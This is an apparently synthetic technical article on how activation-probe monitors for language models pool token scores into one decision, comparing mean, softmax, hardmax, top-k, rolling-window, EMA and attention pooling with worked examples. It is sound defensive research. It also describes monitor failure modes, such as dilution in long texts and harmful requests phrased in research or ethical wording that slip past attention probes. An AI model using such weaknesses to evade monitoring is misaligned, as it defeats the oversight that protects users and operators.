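# Mean, softmax, hardmax and top-k pooling of token scores in activation probes

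## Token scores and why they have to be combined

An activation probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models for problems such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A probe can score every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, but an operator who has to pass or stop a message needs one score for the whole message. The function that combines the token scores into one is called the pooling rule, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same token scores. Common rules are the plain average of the scores (mean pooling), an average weighted towards the high scores (softmax pooling), the single highest score (hardmax pooling) and the average of the k highest scores (top-k pooling).

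### From activations to token scores

A typical language model passes a text through a series of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token, so a text of 100 tokens produces 100 activations per layer. According to Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, these vectors typically have several thousand entries, and some models have 30 layers or fewer while others have 80 or more. Each activation depends only on its token and the ones before it. The word "acid" therefore has a different activation after a question about car batteries than after a question about injuring someone, so a probe, unlike a list of forbidden words, can score the two uses differently.

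A linear probe takes the activation x of one token at a chosen layer, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

Here w is the vector of weights, b is the constant, and z is the token score, also called a logit. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and z measures how far along that direction the token's activation lies. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which is used as a probability during training. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95, and −2 becomes 0.12.

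There are several ways to find w, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two of them. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until they separate positive from negative examples as well as possible. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones and uses the result as w, without fitting the weights. Developers also choose which layer to take activations from. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. Other developers join the vectors from several layers end to end, which makes x longer but doesn't change the formula.

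This takes little extra computation because the model already computes its activations to respond. The probe adds one multiplication and one addition per entry. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about six orders of magnitude less computation than having a second language model read the text.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), the system compares one score per text with a fixed threshold and intervenes if the score is higher. The intervention may be a refusal or a second check by a slower, more accurate classifier. Because the system makes one decision per text, it first has to combine the token scores into a single number.

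### Labels for texts, evidence in tokens

Training data usually doesn't mark which tokens make a harmful text harmful, though such labels would make training easier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The system's training labels apply to a whole exchange, meaning the user's messages together with the model's reply. Token labels would be hard to supply, because a request for a dangerous synthesis may open with forty tokens of ordinary chemistry that are harmless until later tokens give them a different purpose. Copying a harmful text's label onto every token would train the probe to raise its scores on words like "please" and "the".

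Machine learning researchers have called this situation the multiple instance problem since the 1990s. In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) predicted whether molecules would bind to a target. One molecule can take many shapes, and perhaps only one of them binds, but the laboratory result applies to the molecule as a whole. The researchers compared the task to that of a locksmith who receives several key chains, knows that one key on each opens a certain door, and has to work out the shape of that key.

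In multiple instance learning, each training example is a bag of several instances, and only the bag has a label. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive and negative otherwise (Maron and Lozano-Pérez, 1997). For a probe, the text is the bag and the activations of its tokens are the instances.

If texts obeyed that assumption exactly and the probe made no mistakes, hardmax pooling would be the obvious rule, because a text would be harmful if and only if its highest token score was above the threshold. *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) similarly says that, for a pooling layer in a neural network, at least one instance of a positive bag should score high and every instance of a negative bag should score low.

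Neither condition holds well for language. McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, suggest that the right label often depends on every token of the conversation, since each is read in the context of the others. Probes also score some tokens wrongly, and under hardmax pooling one falsely high score is enough to flag a harmless text. Later work on multiple instance learning loosened the standard assumption, for instance by requiring some minimum number of positive instances. Top-k pooling resembles that version.

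Scoring only the last token removes the need to combine scores, but it can miss the evidence, even though the model computes that token's activation from the entire text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which trains probes to tell true statements from false ones, reports that the relevant signal often emerges at other positions.

### Pooling scores and pooling vectors

A detector can score each token and then pool the scores, or it can pool the activation vectors into a single vector and score that once. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), a study of detecting false statements in model answers, compares the two approaches. Pooling the vectors loses the scores of individual tokens, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes for averaging, so an operator can no longer look up which passage triggered the alarm.

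For a linear probe and a plain average, the order makes no difference to the result:

w·[(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n] + b = [(w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·xₙ + b)]/n

The left side averages the vectors and scores the average. The right side scores every vector and averages the scores. The two sides are equal because a dot product distributes over a sum, and because the average of n copies of b is b. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on one averaged vector per text. In some tests, they then applied the same weights to each token separately.

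The equality depends on every step being linear. It generally fails for a probe with a hidden layer, and it fails if one averages the probabilities σ(z) instead of the scores z. For example, two tokens with scores 6 and −2 have an average score of 2, which the sigmoid maps to 0.88. Applying the sigmoid to each score first gives 0.998 and 0.12, which average to only 0.56.

With the maximum, pooling token scores and scoring a pooled vector can give different results, even for a linear probe. Pooling vectors by the maximum means taking the largest value in each dimension separately. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the probe has w = (1, 1) and b = 0, and a text has two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each token scores 0, so the highest token score is 0. The per-dimension maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6. This vector combines the first entry of one token's activation with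 the second entry of the other's, and neither token had that activation.

The per-dimension maximum can also score lower than the best token. With w = (1, −1) and activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), the tokens score 4 and −4, but the per-dimension maximum is (4, 4), which scores 0. This could not happen if every weight were positive or zero, but real probes have weights of both signs.

Fujikawa and Sato mix tokens in this way on purpose. They first pass each activation through a learned layer so that different features of the pooled vector can hold evidence from different parts of an answer. The shared name causes confusion. Their "max pooling", like that of Hazenoot and colleagues, takes the maximum in each dimension of the vectors, whereas the "Max" probe of McKenzie and colleagues takes the maximum over token scores, which is what hardmax pooling means.

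### Measuring the errors

A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts it catches, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR.

Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing probes because, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, it requires a fixed threshold, and thresholds are not comparable across probes whose scores lie on different scales. Pooling rules have the same problem. A text's highest token score is never below its mean token score, so a threshold that suits one rule may be useless for another.

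The usual remedy is to try every threshold and plot the TPR against the FPR. The area under this curve, the AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 of them at an FPR of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, or 125 for every harmful one it catches. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless messages. If each flag means a refusal, even a low rate can be a problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this rate and the computation it required limited its practical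 use. A first filter that only sends texts on to a better classifier can have a much higher FPR, because its false alarms use computing time but users never notice them.

Researchers therefore often report the TPR at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless test texts exceed it, then measure the fraction of harmful texts above it. The figure is easy to interpret but noisy, because with 1,000 harmless test texts, the threshold depends on which ten of them happen to score highest.

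Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose log-space AUROC as a compromise. It is the area under the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic axis, here from 0.001 to 0.1. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1, and FPRs above 0.1 don't count. On a linear axis, the whole range up to 0.01 takes up only one hundredth of the width. Dividing the area by the width of the logarithmic axis gives a perfect monitor a score of 1 and random guessing about 0.02, so a log-space AUROC of 0.5 is far better than chance.

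All these figures also depend on the test texts. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on several kinds of harmless text, including ordinary long prompts and "hard negatives", which resemble attacks but aren't. A rule can do well on one kind and badly on another.

### Whole-text and streaming decisions

Some monitors have the complete text before they must act. Kramár and colleagues check only the user's prompt, which is finished before the model starts to answer, so they can use any pooling rule. But when a reply appears on the user's screen as the model generates it, a monitor that waits for the last token can act only after the user has read the rest.

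A streaming monitor has to decide at each token without seeing the tokens that follow. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating, at every position t, the probability that the exchange is harmful given tokens 1 to t. Each token score depends only on the text so far, but the average over a whole reply can't be computed until the reply is complete. A streaming monitor can instead use the average so far, the average of the last few tokens (a rolling mean), or an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

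If the system halts a reply the first time the running score crosses the threshold, it flags exactly those replies whose highest running score is above the threshold. The rule therefore depends on a maximum, even though the running score is an average. Training is also difficult because the labels still describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with an innocent paragraph, and a good streaming probe should give that paragraph low scores despite the label.

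### Two messages

Two invented messages illustrate the choice between rules. Each has 100 tokens, and most score −2, which is mild evidence that the text is harmless.

| Message | High-scoring tokens | Remaining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 token at 6 | 99 tokens at −2 |
| B | 8 tokens at 3, in a row | 92 tokens at −2 |

Message A might be a student's question about the history of medicine that names a dangerous pathogen once. He et al. note that harmless expert discussion often contains the same terms as harmful requests, and a single such term can produce an isolated high score. Message B might contain an eight-token request for instructions on producing something dangerous. None of its tokens scores as high as the one in A, but all eight neighbouring tokens have raised scores.

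If a token counts as positive whenever its score is above 0, both messages are positive bags under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, which does not rank one positive bag above another. The argument for scoring A higher is that it contains the strongest single piece of evidence in either message, which would matter if one token really could make a text harmful. The argument for scoring B higher is that a probe is less likely to be wrong about a whole phrase than about a word, although neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their errors may well be correlated. An operator who can flag only one of the two needs to know how often harmless messages contain a lone token scoring 6.

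## How mean, softmax, hardmax and top-k weight the tokens

Whether message A or message B gets the higher score depends on how much weight the pooling rule gives to each token. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the token scores of a text with n tokens, and S the pooled score. Most pooling rules are weighted averages:

S = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so S lies between the lowest and the highest token score. Mean, hardmax, top-k and softmax pooling differ only in these weights.

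### Mean, hardmax and top-k

Mean pooling gives every token the weight 1/n:

S = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n

In message A, the token scoring 6 has 1% of the weight, and S = (6 − 198)/100 = −1.92. In message B, S = (24 − 184)/100 = −1.60. Both are close to −2, the score of the ordinary tokens, so a monitor that uses the mean has to place any threshold between the two messages in a gap of only 0.32.

Hardmax pooling gives the highest-scoring token a weight of 1 and all others 0:

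S = max(z₁, …, zₙ)

Message A scores 6 and message B scores 3. Message B would still score 3 if seven of its eight high tokens fell to −2, because the number of high tokens doesn't affect the score.

For top-k pooling, let z₍₁₎ be the highest token score, z₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on:

S = (z₍₁₎ + z₍₂₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎)/k

Top-k pooling is the same as hardmax pooling when k = 1, because only the highest score remains, and the same as mean pooling when k = n, because the average includes every score. As k grows from 1 to n, S never rises, because each added score is no higher than those already in the average. At k = 8, message A averages one 6 and seven −2s and scores −1, while message B scores 3. B also ranks first at k = 2, where A scores 2 and B still scores 3.

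### Softmax pooling and its temperature

Softmax pooling computes the weights from the scores themselves, with a temperature φ:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ/φ) / (e^(z₁/φ) + … + e^(zₙ/φ))

S = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

McKenzie and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use this rule for activation probes, and they set φ to 5. A token that scores φ points higher than another gets e ≈ 2.72 times its weight. In message A, the high token scores 8 points more than each ordinary token. At φ = 1, it therefore gets e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of each ordinary token, or 96.8% of the total, and the message scores 5.74. At φ = 5, it gets only e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 times the weight of each ordinary token, or 4.8% of the total, and the message scores −1.62.

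At a temperature of φ = 1, the eight high tokens in message B together hold 92.8% of the weight, and the message scores 2.64. At φ = 5, they hold 19.1%, and the message scores −1.04. Softmax pooling therefore ranks A higher at φ = 1 and B higher at φ = 5. The order changes at about φ = 2.15.

As φ grows without bound, every exponent zᵢ/φ tends to 0 and every exponential tends to 1, so each weight tends to 1/n and S tends to the mean. If m is the highest token score, dividing the top and bottom of each weight by e^(m/φ) turns the exponentials into e^((zᵢ−m)/φ). As φ shrinks to 0, this exponential stays at 1 for tokens that score m and tends to 0 for all others, because their exponents tend to minus infinity. All the weight ends up on tokens that score m, so S tends to m, even if several tokens tie. The derivative of S with respect to 1/φ is the weighted variance of the scores, which is never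 negative, so lowering the temperature never lowers the pooled score.

The formula is older than activation probes. In reinforcement learning it is called the Boltzmann operator. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) writes it with β = 1/φ and gives the same two limits. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) applies it to recordings whose labels list the sounds in a clip but not their times, just as a text's label doesn't show which tokens it applies to. There, α = 1/φ is learned separately for each kind of sound. On synthetic street recordings in which each sound lasted at most three of the ten seconds, a version with a maximum allowed α learned that maximum for every kind of sound, which is the setting closest to hardmax.

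The effect of a softmax temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If every score is c times as large and φ stays the same, the result is c times what the original scores would have given at temperature φ/c. For example, if a probe's weight vector were 2.5 times as long, every score would be 2.5 times as large, and a temperature of 5 would work like a temperature of 2 on the original scores. Message A would score 2.11 and message B 1.43, reversing their original order at φ = 5. Under mean, hardmax or top-k pooling, multiplying all scores by a positive number never changes the order of the messages. Training determines the length of w, so fixing φ in advance does not fix how sharply the softmax weights favour high scores.

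The range of the scores also limits how much weight one token can have. McFee and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between a and b, no weight can exceed

e^((b−a)/φ) / (e^((b−a)/φ) + n − 1)

A token reaches this limit when it scores b and all others score a, as in message A. It then holds half the weight when (b − a)/φ equals ln(n − 1), which happens in message A when φ is about 1.74. The limit also depends on n, the length of the text.

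The bound has a large effect when the inputs are probabilities, because probabilities differ by at most 1. At φ = 1, no token in a text of 100 tokens can then have more than 2.7% of the weight, compared with 1% under the mean. McFee and colleagues had used this form of softmax in earlier work and introduced α to avoid the limit. If we apply the sigmoid to the token scores of the two messages and then pool them with softmax at φ = 1, A gets 0.14 and B gets 0.26. B therefore ranks first, whereas pooling the logits at the same temperature ranks A first.

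These differences explain two descriptions of softmax pooling that seem to conflict. McKenzie et al. group it with mean and attention pooling, as a rule that takes all tokens into account, while He et al. group it with hardmax, as a rule that emphasises a small number of high scores. For message A, McKenzie et al.'s description fits φ = 5 and He et al.'s fits φ = 1. If a comparison reports results for "softmax" without the temperature and the spread of the token scores, readers can't tell which behaviour it measured.

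The name can also refer to pooling activations instead of token scores, as "max" and "softmax" do in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

### Averages over neighbouring tokens

None of the rules so far depends on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the 100 scores of message B would not change their results. Two other rules take the maximum over local averages, so they give a higher result when high scores are close together.

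The maximum of rolling means averages every run of T consecutive scores and keeps the highest average:

S = max over i of (zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁ + … + zᵢ₊T₋₁)/T

The highest mean over any window of T consecutive tokens equals hardmax at T = 1 and the mean at T = n, so this rule also interpolates between them. McKenzie et al. use T = 40. With a window of 10, message A scores (6 − 18)/10 = −1.2 and message B scores (24 − 4)/10 = 2. With a window of 40, the scores are −1.8 and −1.0, because even the best window in message B contains 32 ordinary tokens. He et al. combine windows with top-k pooling by averaging the scores over 16 tokens at each position and then taking the mean of the eight highest averages. Neighbouring windows overlap, so these averages can share high-scoring tokens.

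The other rule takes the maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed it for probes, and Kramár and colleagues give the formula:

E₀ = 0, Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, S = max over t of Eₜ

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of McFee and colleagues). Both groups set it to 0.5, so the latest token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Suppose the high tokens come well after the start, when the average has settled near −2. The single high token in message A raises the average to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. In message B, each of the eight high tokens halves the distance between the average and 3, so the average reaches 2.98. A smaller α makes the average less sensitive to any one token. At α = 0.1, the high token in A would raise the average only to −1.2, and the eight in B would raise it to 0.85.

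The starting value can also affect the maximum. If the average starts at 0, every token scores −2 and α is 0.5, the average is highest at the first token, where it is −1, and then falls towards −2.

Local averages rank message B above message A only because B's high-scoring tokens are adjacent. If those tokens were 12 apart, top-8 pooling would still give 3, but the best 10-token window would contain only one of them and score −1.5, and the EMA would peak at about 0.5. Both scores are below message A's, so the ranking would reverse. Whether that is a fault depends on the harmful texts, since a single-sentence request keeps its evidence together but a long exchange may spread it over several passages.

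| Rule | Message A | Message B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | 6.00 | 3.00 | A |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 5.74 | 2.64 | A |
| Maximum of EMA, α = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.98 | B |
| Top-8 | −1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 10 | −1.20 | 2.00 | B |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | −1.62 | −1.04 | B |
| Mean | −1.92 | −1.60 | B |

With a threshold of 0, the rules in the first three rows flag both messages, top-8 and the rolling means flag only B, and the last two flag neither. But each rule needs its own threshold, so how it ranks the two messages matters more than the scores themselves.

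### Raising one token's score

The derivative ∂S/∂zⱼ measures how much the pooled score changes when token j's score changes slightly. It also determines how strongly that token influences the probe's weights during training.

For the mean, the derivative of the pooled score with respect to a token's score is 1/n for every token. For hardmax, it is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for all others. For top-k, it is 1/k for the k highest-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest. At an exact tie the derivative doesn't exist, and software typically picks one of the tied tokens. In each case the derivative equals the token's weight, because a small change in one score doesn't change the weights.

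Softmax pooling is different because changing zⱼ also changes the weights. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

∂S/∂zⱼ = wⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢ · ∂wᵢ/∂zⱼ

When zⱼ rises, the weight of token j grows at the rate wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)/φ, and the weight of every other token i shrinks at the rate wᵢwⱼ/φ. Substituting these rates, the sum becomes wⱼzⱼ/φ − wⱼ(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)/φ. The expression in brackets is S, so

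∂S/∂zⱼ = wⱼ(1 + (zⱼ − S)/φ)

The weight wⱼ is always positive, but the other factor is negative whenever zⱼ is less than S − φ. Raising the score of such a token lowers the pooled score because it shifts weight away from tokens that score much higher, and this shift has a larger effect than the increase in the token's own score.

In message A at φ = 1, S − φ is 4.74, so all 99 ordinary tokens are below the limit. Suppose one of them rises from −2 to 4, perhaps because the student names a second, less dangerous pathogen. The pooled score falls from 5.74 to 5.54. The second token would have to reach about 5.74 to bring the pooled score back to its original value. If all 99 ordinary tokens rose to 4, the pooled score would drop to 4.14, even though no token's score had fallen.

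This doesn't happen at every temperature. At φ = 5, S − φ is −6.62 for message A, and no token scores that low. The derivative cannot be negative if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most φ, because S is never above the highest score.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the same formula for sound detection at φ = 1 and concludes that the derivative is always positive. This is consistent with the condition above, because the paper's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the gap never exceeds the temperature. The logits of a linear probe are unbounded, so the gap can exceed it.

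Wang and colleagues also study linear softmax, in which each time frame's weight is proportional to its probability. The derivative of the pooled probability with respect to a frame's probability is negative when the frame's probability is less than half the pooled one. They consider this an advantage because, when a recording contains the sound, training raises the high probabilities and lowers the low ones, which helps to locate the sound in time. *Power pooling* (2020), which proposes an adaptive rule for the same task, gives the same explanation. Linear softmax does not work directly on a probe's logits, because logits can be negative. For message A it would give −2.25, which is lower than every token score in the message.

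A mixture function is an average whose weights depend on its inputs. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, note that many useful averages of this kind can fall when one input rises, and they propose the weaker requirement that the result never fall when all inputs rise by the same amount. Softmax pooling meets this requirement because adding a constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the weights, so S rises by exactly that constant. *Mixture functions and their monotonicity* (2019) studies conditions on the weighting function under which the result also never falls when a single input rises.

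Wilkin and Beliakov defend averages that break the stricter requirement with an example from image processing. A pixel that is much brighter than its neighbours may be noise, so a representative value for the region need not rise with it. This argument gives little support to softmax pooling in a monitor. Raising a token score that is already above the pooled score S always raises S, so an isolated high score always counts. Only low-scoring tokens can lower S when their scores rise. Wilkin and Beliakov also note that in decision problems, an increase in one criterion should not reduce the overall score. A monitor that decides whether to flag a text is closer to a decision problem.

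### Log-mean-exp

A related formula has the same two limits without this defect. Log-mean-exp pooling averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm:

L = φ · ln((e^(z₁/φ) + … + e^(zₙ/φ))/n)

Asadi and Littman call log-mean-exp (L) mellowmax. Its derivative with respect to zⱼ is the softmax weight wⱼ, which is positive, so raising a token's score always raises L. In the example above, with φ = 1, raising the score of one token in message A from −2 to 4 increases log-mean-exp from 1.43 to 1.55 but lowers the softmax-pooled score.

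Suppose W tokens share the highest score m. Factoring e^(m/φ) out of the sum gives L = m + φ · ln(W/n) plus a term that vanishes as φ shrinks. Since ln(W/n) is fixed, L tends to m as φ tends to 0. When φ is large, each exponential is close to 1 + zᵢ/φ, so their average is close to 1 + z̄/φ, where z̄ is the mean score. Since ln(1 + x) is close to x for small x, multiplying the logarithm by φ gives a value close to z̄.

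At the same temperature, log-mean-exp gives lower scores than softmax pooling unless all tokens score the same:

| Temperature | Message A, softmax | Message A, log-mean-exp | Message B, softmax | Message B, log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | 5.74 | 1.43 | 2.64 | 0.55 |
| φ = 5 | −1.62 | −1.81 | −1.04 | −1.36 |

The difference is φ(ln n − H), where H = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ is the entropy of the softmax weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The number e^H can be read as the effective number of tokens in the average. For message A it is 1.3 at φ = 1 and 96 at φ = 5.

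Another reason Asadi and Littman preferred log-mean-exp is that it never magnifies errors. If no token score is wrong by more than ε, the sum of the exponentials is wrong by a factor of at most e^(ε/φ), so L is wrong by at most ε. The mean, hardmax and top-k have the same property, but softmax pooling doesn't. With softmax pooling at φ = 1.74, the high token in message A has half the weight and the message scores about 2. If the probe scored the high token half a point too high and every other token half a point too low, the pooled score would be about 3.3, so an error of 0.5 per token would become an error of almost 1.3.

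In reinforcement learning, magnified errors can do more damage because the program feeds each result into the next calculation. Asadi and Littman built a small problem with two states and two actions in which value estimates based on the Boltzmann operator kept jumping between two solutions and never settled. Even in reinforcement learning, the defect does not always matter in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that replacing the maximum with softmax in deep Q-networks, a standard type of reinforcement-learning system, improved their test scores. A probe pools each text once and doesn't reuse the result, so this jumping has no direct counterpart in monitoring, but the pooled score is still sensitive to errors in token scores.

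### Separating weight from score

Under softmax pooling, a token can have a large weight only if it has a high score. Attention pooling removes that link by using two learned vectors, a query q that sets the weights and a value vector v that sets the scores:

aᵢ = e^(q·xᵢ) / (e^(q·x₁) + … + e^(q·xₙ))

S = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of token i. If q is v divided by φ, the formula becomes softmax pooling. If q is zero, all weights are equal and the formula becomes the mean. The research group EleutherAI starts training its attention probes from this mean. Its probes also have a learned preference for early or late positions. If the preference for late positions is infinitely strong, the last token gets all the weight.

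Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, and Bajwa and Poesio describe the steps in reverse order. They average the activation vectors with the attention weights and then score the result. For a linear probe, this gives the same number as scoring each token first and then averaging the scores, as is also true of the plain average.

The second vector lets a token have a large weight because it makes the text look harmless. McKenzie and colleagues show this with two prompts. In the first, "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high weights, and the probe classified the prompt as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" had lower scores and the largest weights, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. Softmax pooling could not have weighted the second prompt this way, because at any temperature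 it gives the highest-scoring token at least as much weight as any other.

Suppose the query gave an attention value q·x of 3 to each of ten ordinary tokens in message A that show the question is about history, and 0 to all other tokens. The alarming token would then have 0.3% of the weight, less than under the mean, and the message would score −1.97. The probe could miss a harmful request in the same way if the request used the vocabulary of research. McKenzie and colleagues' probe failed on some prompts that put unethical requests in ethical language, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering".

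Raising a token's value v·xⱼ while its weight aⱼ stays fixed never lowers S, because the derivative of S with respect to v·xⱼ is aⱼ, which is never negative. But changing an activation usually changes both the value and the weight, so attention pooling can still show the behaviour seen with softmax.

The separation also makes individual token scores harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues show that on recordings without the target sound, training can fit the label by moving weight to frames with low scores, which leaves high scores elsewhere uncorrected. For a test recording that contained speech and bicycle noise but no bus, their attention system correctly predicted no bus overall, yet it gave high bus probabilities to about two seconds of audio that had little weight. An operator who uses an attention probe's token scores to find the passage that triggered an alarm therefore needs to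 look at the weights too.

Kramár and colleagues use several pairs of query and value vectors, called heads, and add up their results. They first pass each activation through a small neural network, whose output for token j is yⱼ. In their MultiMax probe, a maximum replaces the weighted average in each head:

S = max over j of (v₁·yⱼ) + … + max over j of (v_H·yⱼ)

H is now the number of heads. Within one head this is hardmax pooling, but different heads can select different tokens. The sum is at least as high as the highest total that any single token gets across all heads. Another of their designs computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A token's weight therefore depends on the query, and the token affects only the windows that contain it.

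## Why text length changes what each rule detects

Messages A and B have 100 tokens each, but a prompt that includes several code repositories can have close to a million. Suppose the student who wrote message A pastes in lecture notes, and every added token scores −2. The only evidence is still the one token that scores 6. Under mean and softmax pooling, the message's score falls towards −2 as the notes get longer. Under hardmax pooling it stays at 6, but longer harmless texts are also more likely to contain a high-scoring token by chance.

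### Dilution

Under softmax pooling, a token that scores Δ points above n − 1 equal others reaches the bound that McFee and colleagues proved, so its weight is

w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ/φ))

and the pooled score is wΔ above the background. In message A, Δ is 8. At φ = 1, the 99 ordinary tokens together have only 3% of the high token's weight, but 9,999 would have 3.4 times its weight and a million would have 335 times.

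| Tokens in message A | Weight of high token, φ = 1 | Softmax, φ = 1 | Softmax, φ = 5 | Mean | Hardmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.8% | 5.74 | −1.62 | −1.92 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | −0.16 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | −1.98 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 6 |

Under the mean, the high token adds Δ/n to the score, which is 0.08 at 100 tokens and 0.000008 at a million. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave this as the reason their mean probe did worse on long inputs, so they used the maximum of an exponential moving average.

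To keep half the softmax weight, the high token must score φ ln(n − 1) above the other tokens. At φ = 1, this gap is 4.6 points for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. At φ = 5, the gaps are five times as large. If m tokens share the high score, the gap required for them to hold half the weight together falls to φ ln((n − m)/m), so the eight high tokens in message B reduce it by about 2.1 points at φ = 1.

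A longer text dilutes the mean and softmax scores only if a smaller share of its tokens score high. Repeating every score in a text ten times leaves both unchanged. If the evidence runs through a whole conversation, as McKenzie and colleagues suggest it often does for high-stakes requests, a longer conversation contains more of it, so dilution is not a problem.

The same effect occurs inside language models, whose attention layers also use softmax weights. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all scores lie within a range of width δ, every weight lies between e^(−δ/φ)/n and e^(δ/φ)/n. For fixed δ and φ, every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however the scores are arranged. The paper reports an average δ of 5.7 across the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B model on a code file of about 4,000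 tokens. At φ = 1, that range limits any one token to about 7% of the weight. The measurement covers attention scores, not probe scores, but the bound also applies to attention pooling, where q·x is the score that sets the weight.

They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Adjusting the temperature to how spread out the attention weights were raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0%. They argue that setting the temperature to zero after training wouldn't solve the problem either, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

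Another approach is to lower the temperature as the text gets longer. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes one way to do this, Scalable Softmax, in connection with a model for tabular data. The method multiplies the scores by s ln n, where s is a learned number. This is the same as setting φ to 1/(s ln n), which turns e^(−Δ/φ) into n^(−sΔ). As n grows, the weight of the high token tends to 1 if Δ is greater than 1/s and to 0 if it is smaller. If φ were 1 at 100 tokens, it would be 0.5 at 10,000 and 0.33 at a million, and message A would score almost 6 at both longer lengths.

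Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that ln n is the critical rate for a simplified model of attention. But the right rate depends on how many other scores lie close to the maximum. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that this dependence explains why earlier analyses arrived at rates from (ln n)^(1/2) to (ln n)². A developer would therefore need to know the distribution of a probe's token scores before choosing a schedule. Lowering the temperature also brings softmax pooling closer to hardmax, which has a different problem with long texts.

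### Chance peaks

Suppose each token of a harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. Hardmax flags the text unless every token stays below, so the probability of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.00001, hardmax flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens, 9.5% of those with 10,000 tokens and 99.995% of those with a million tokens.

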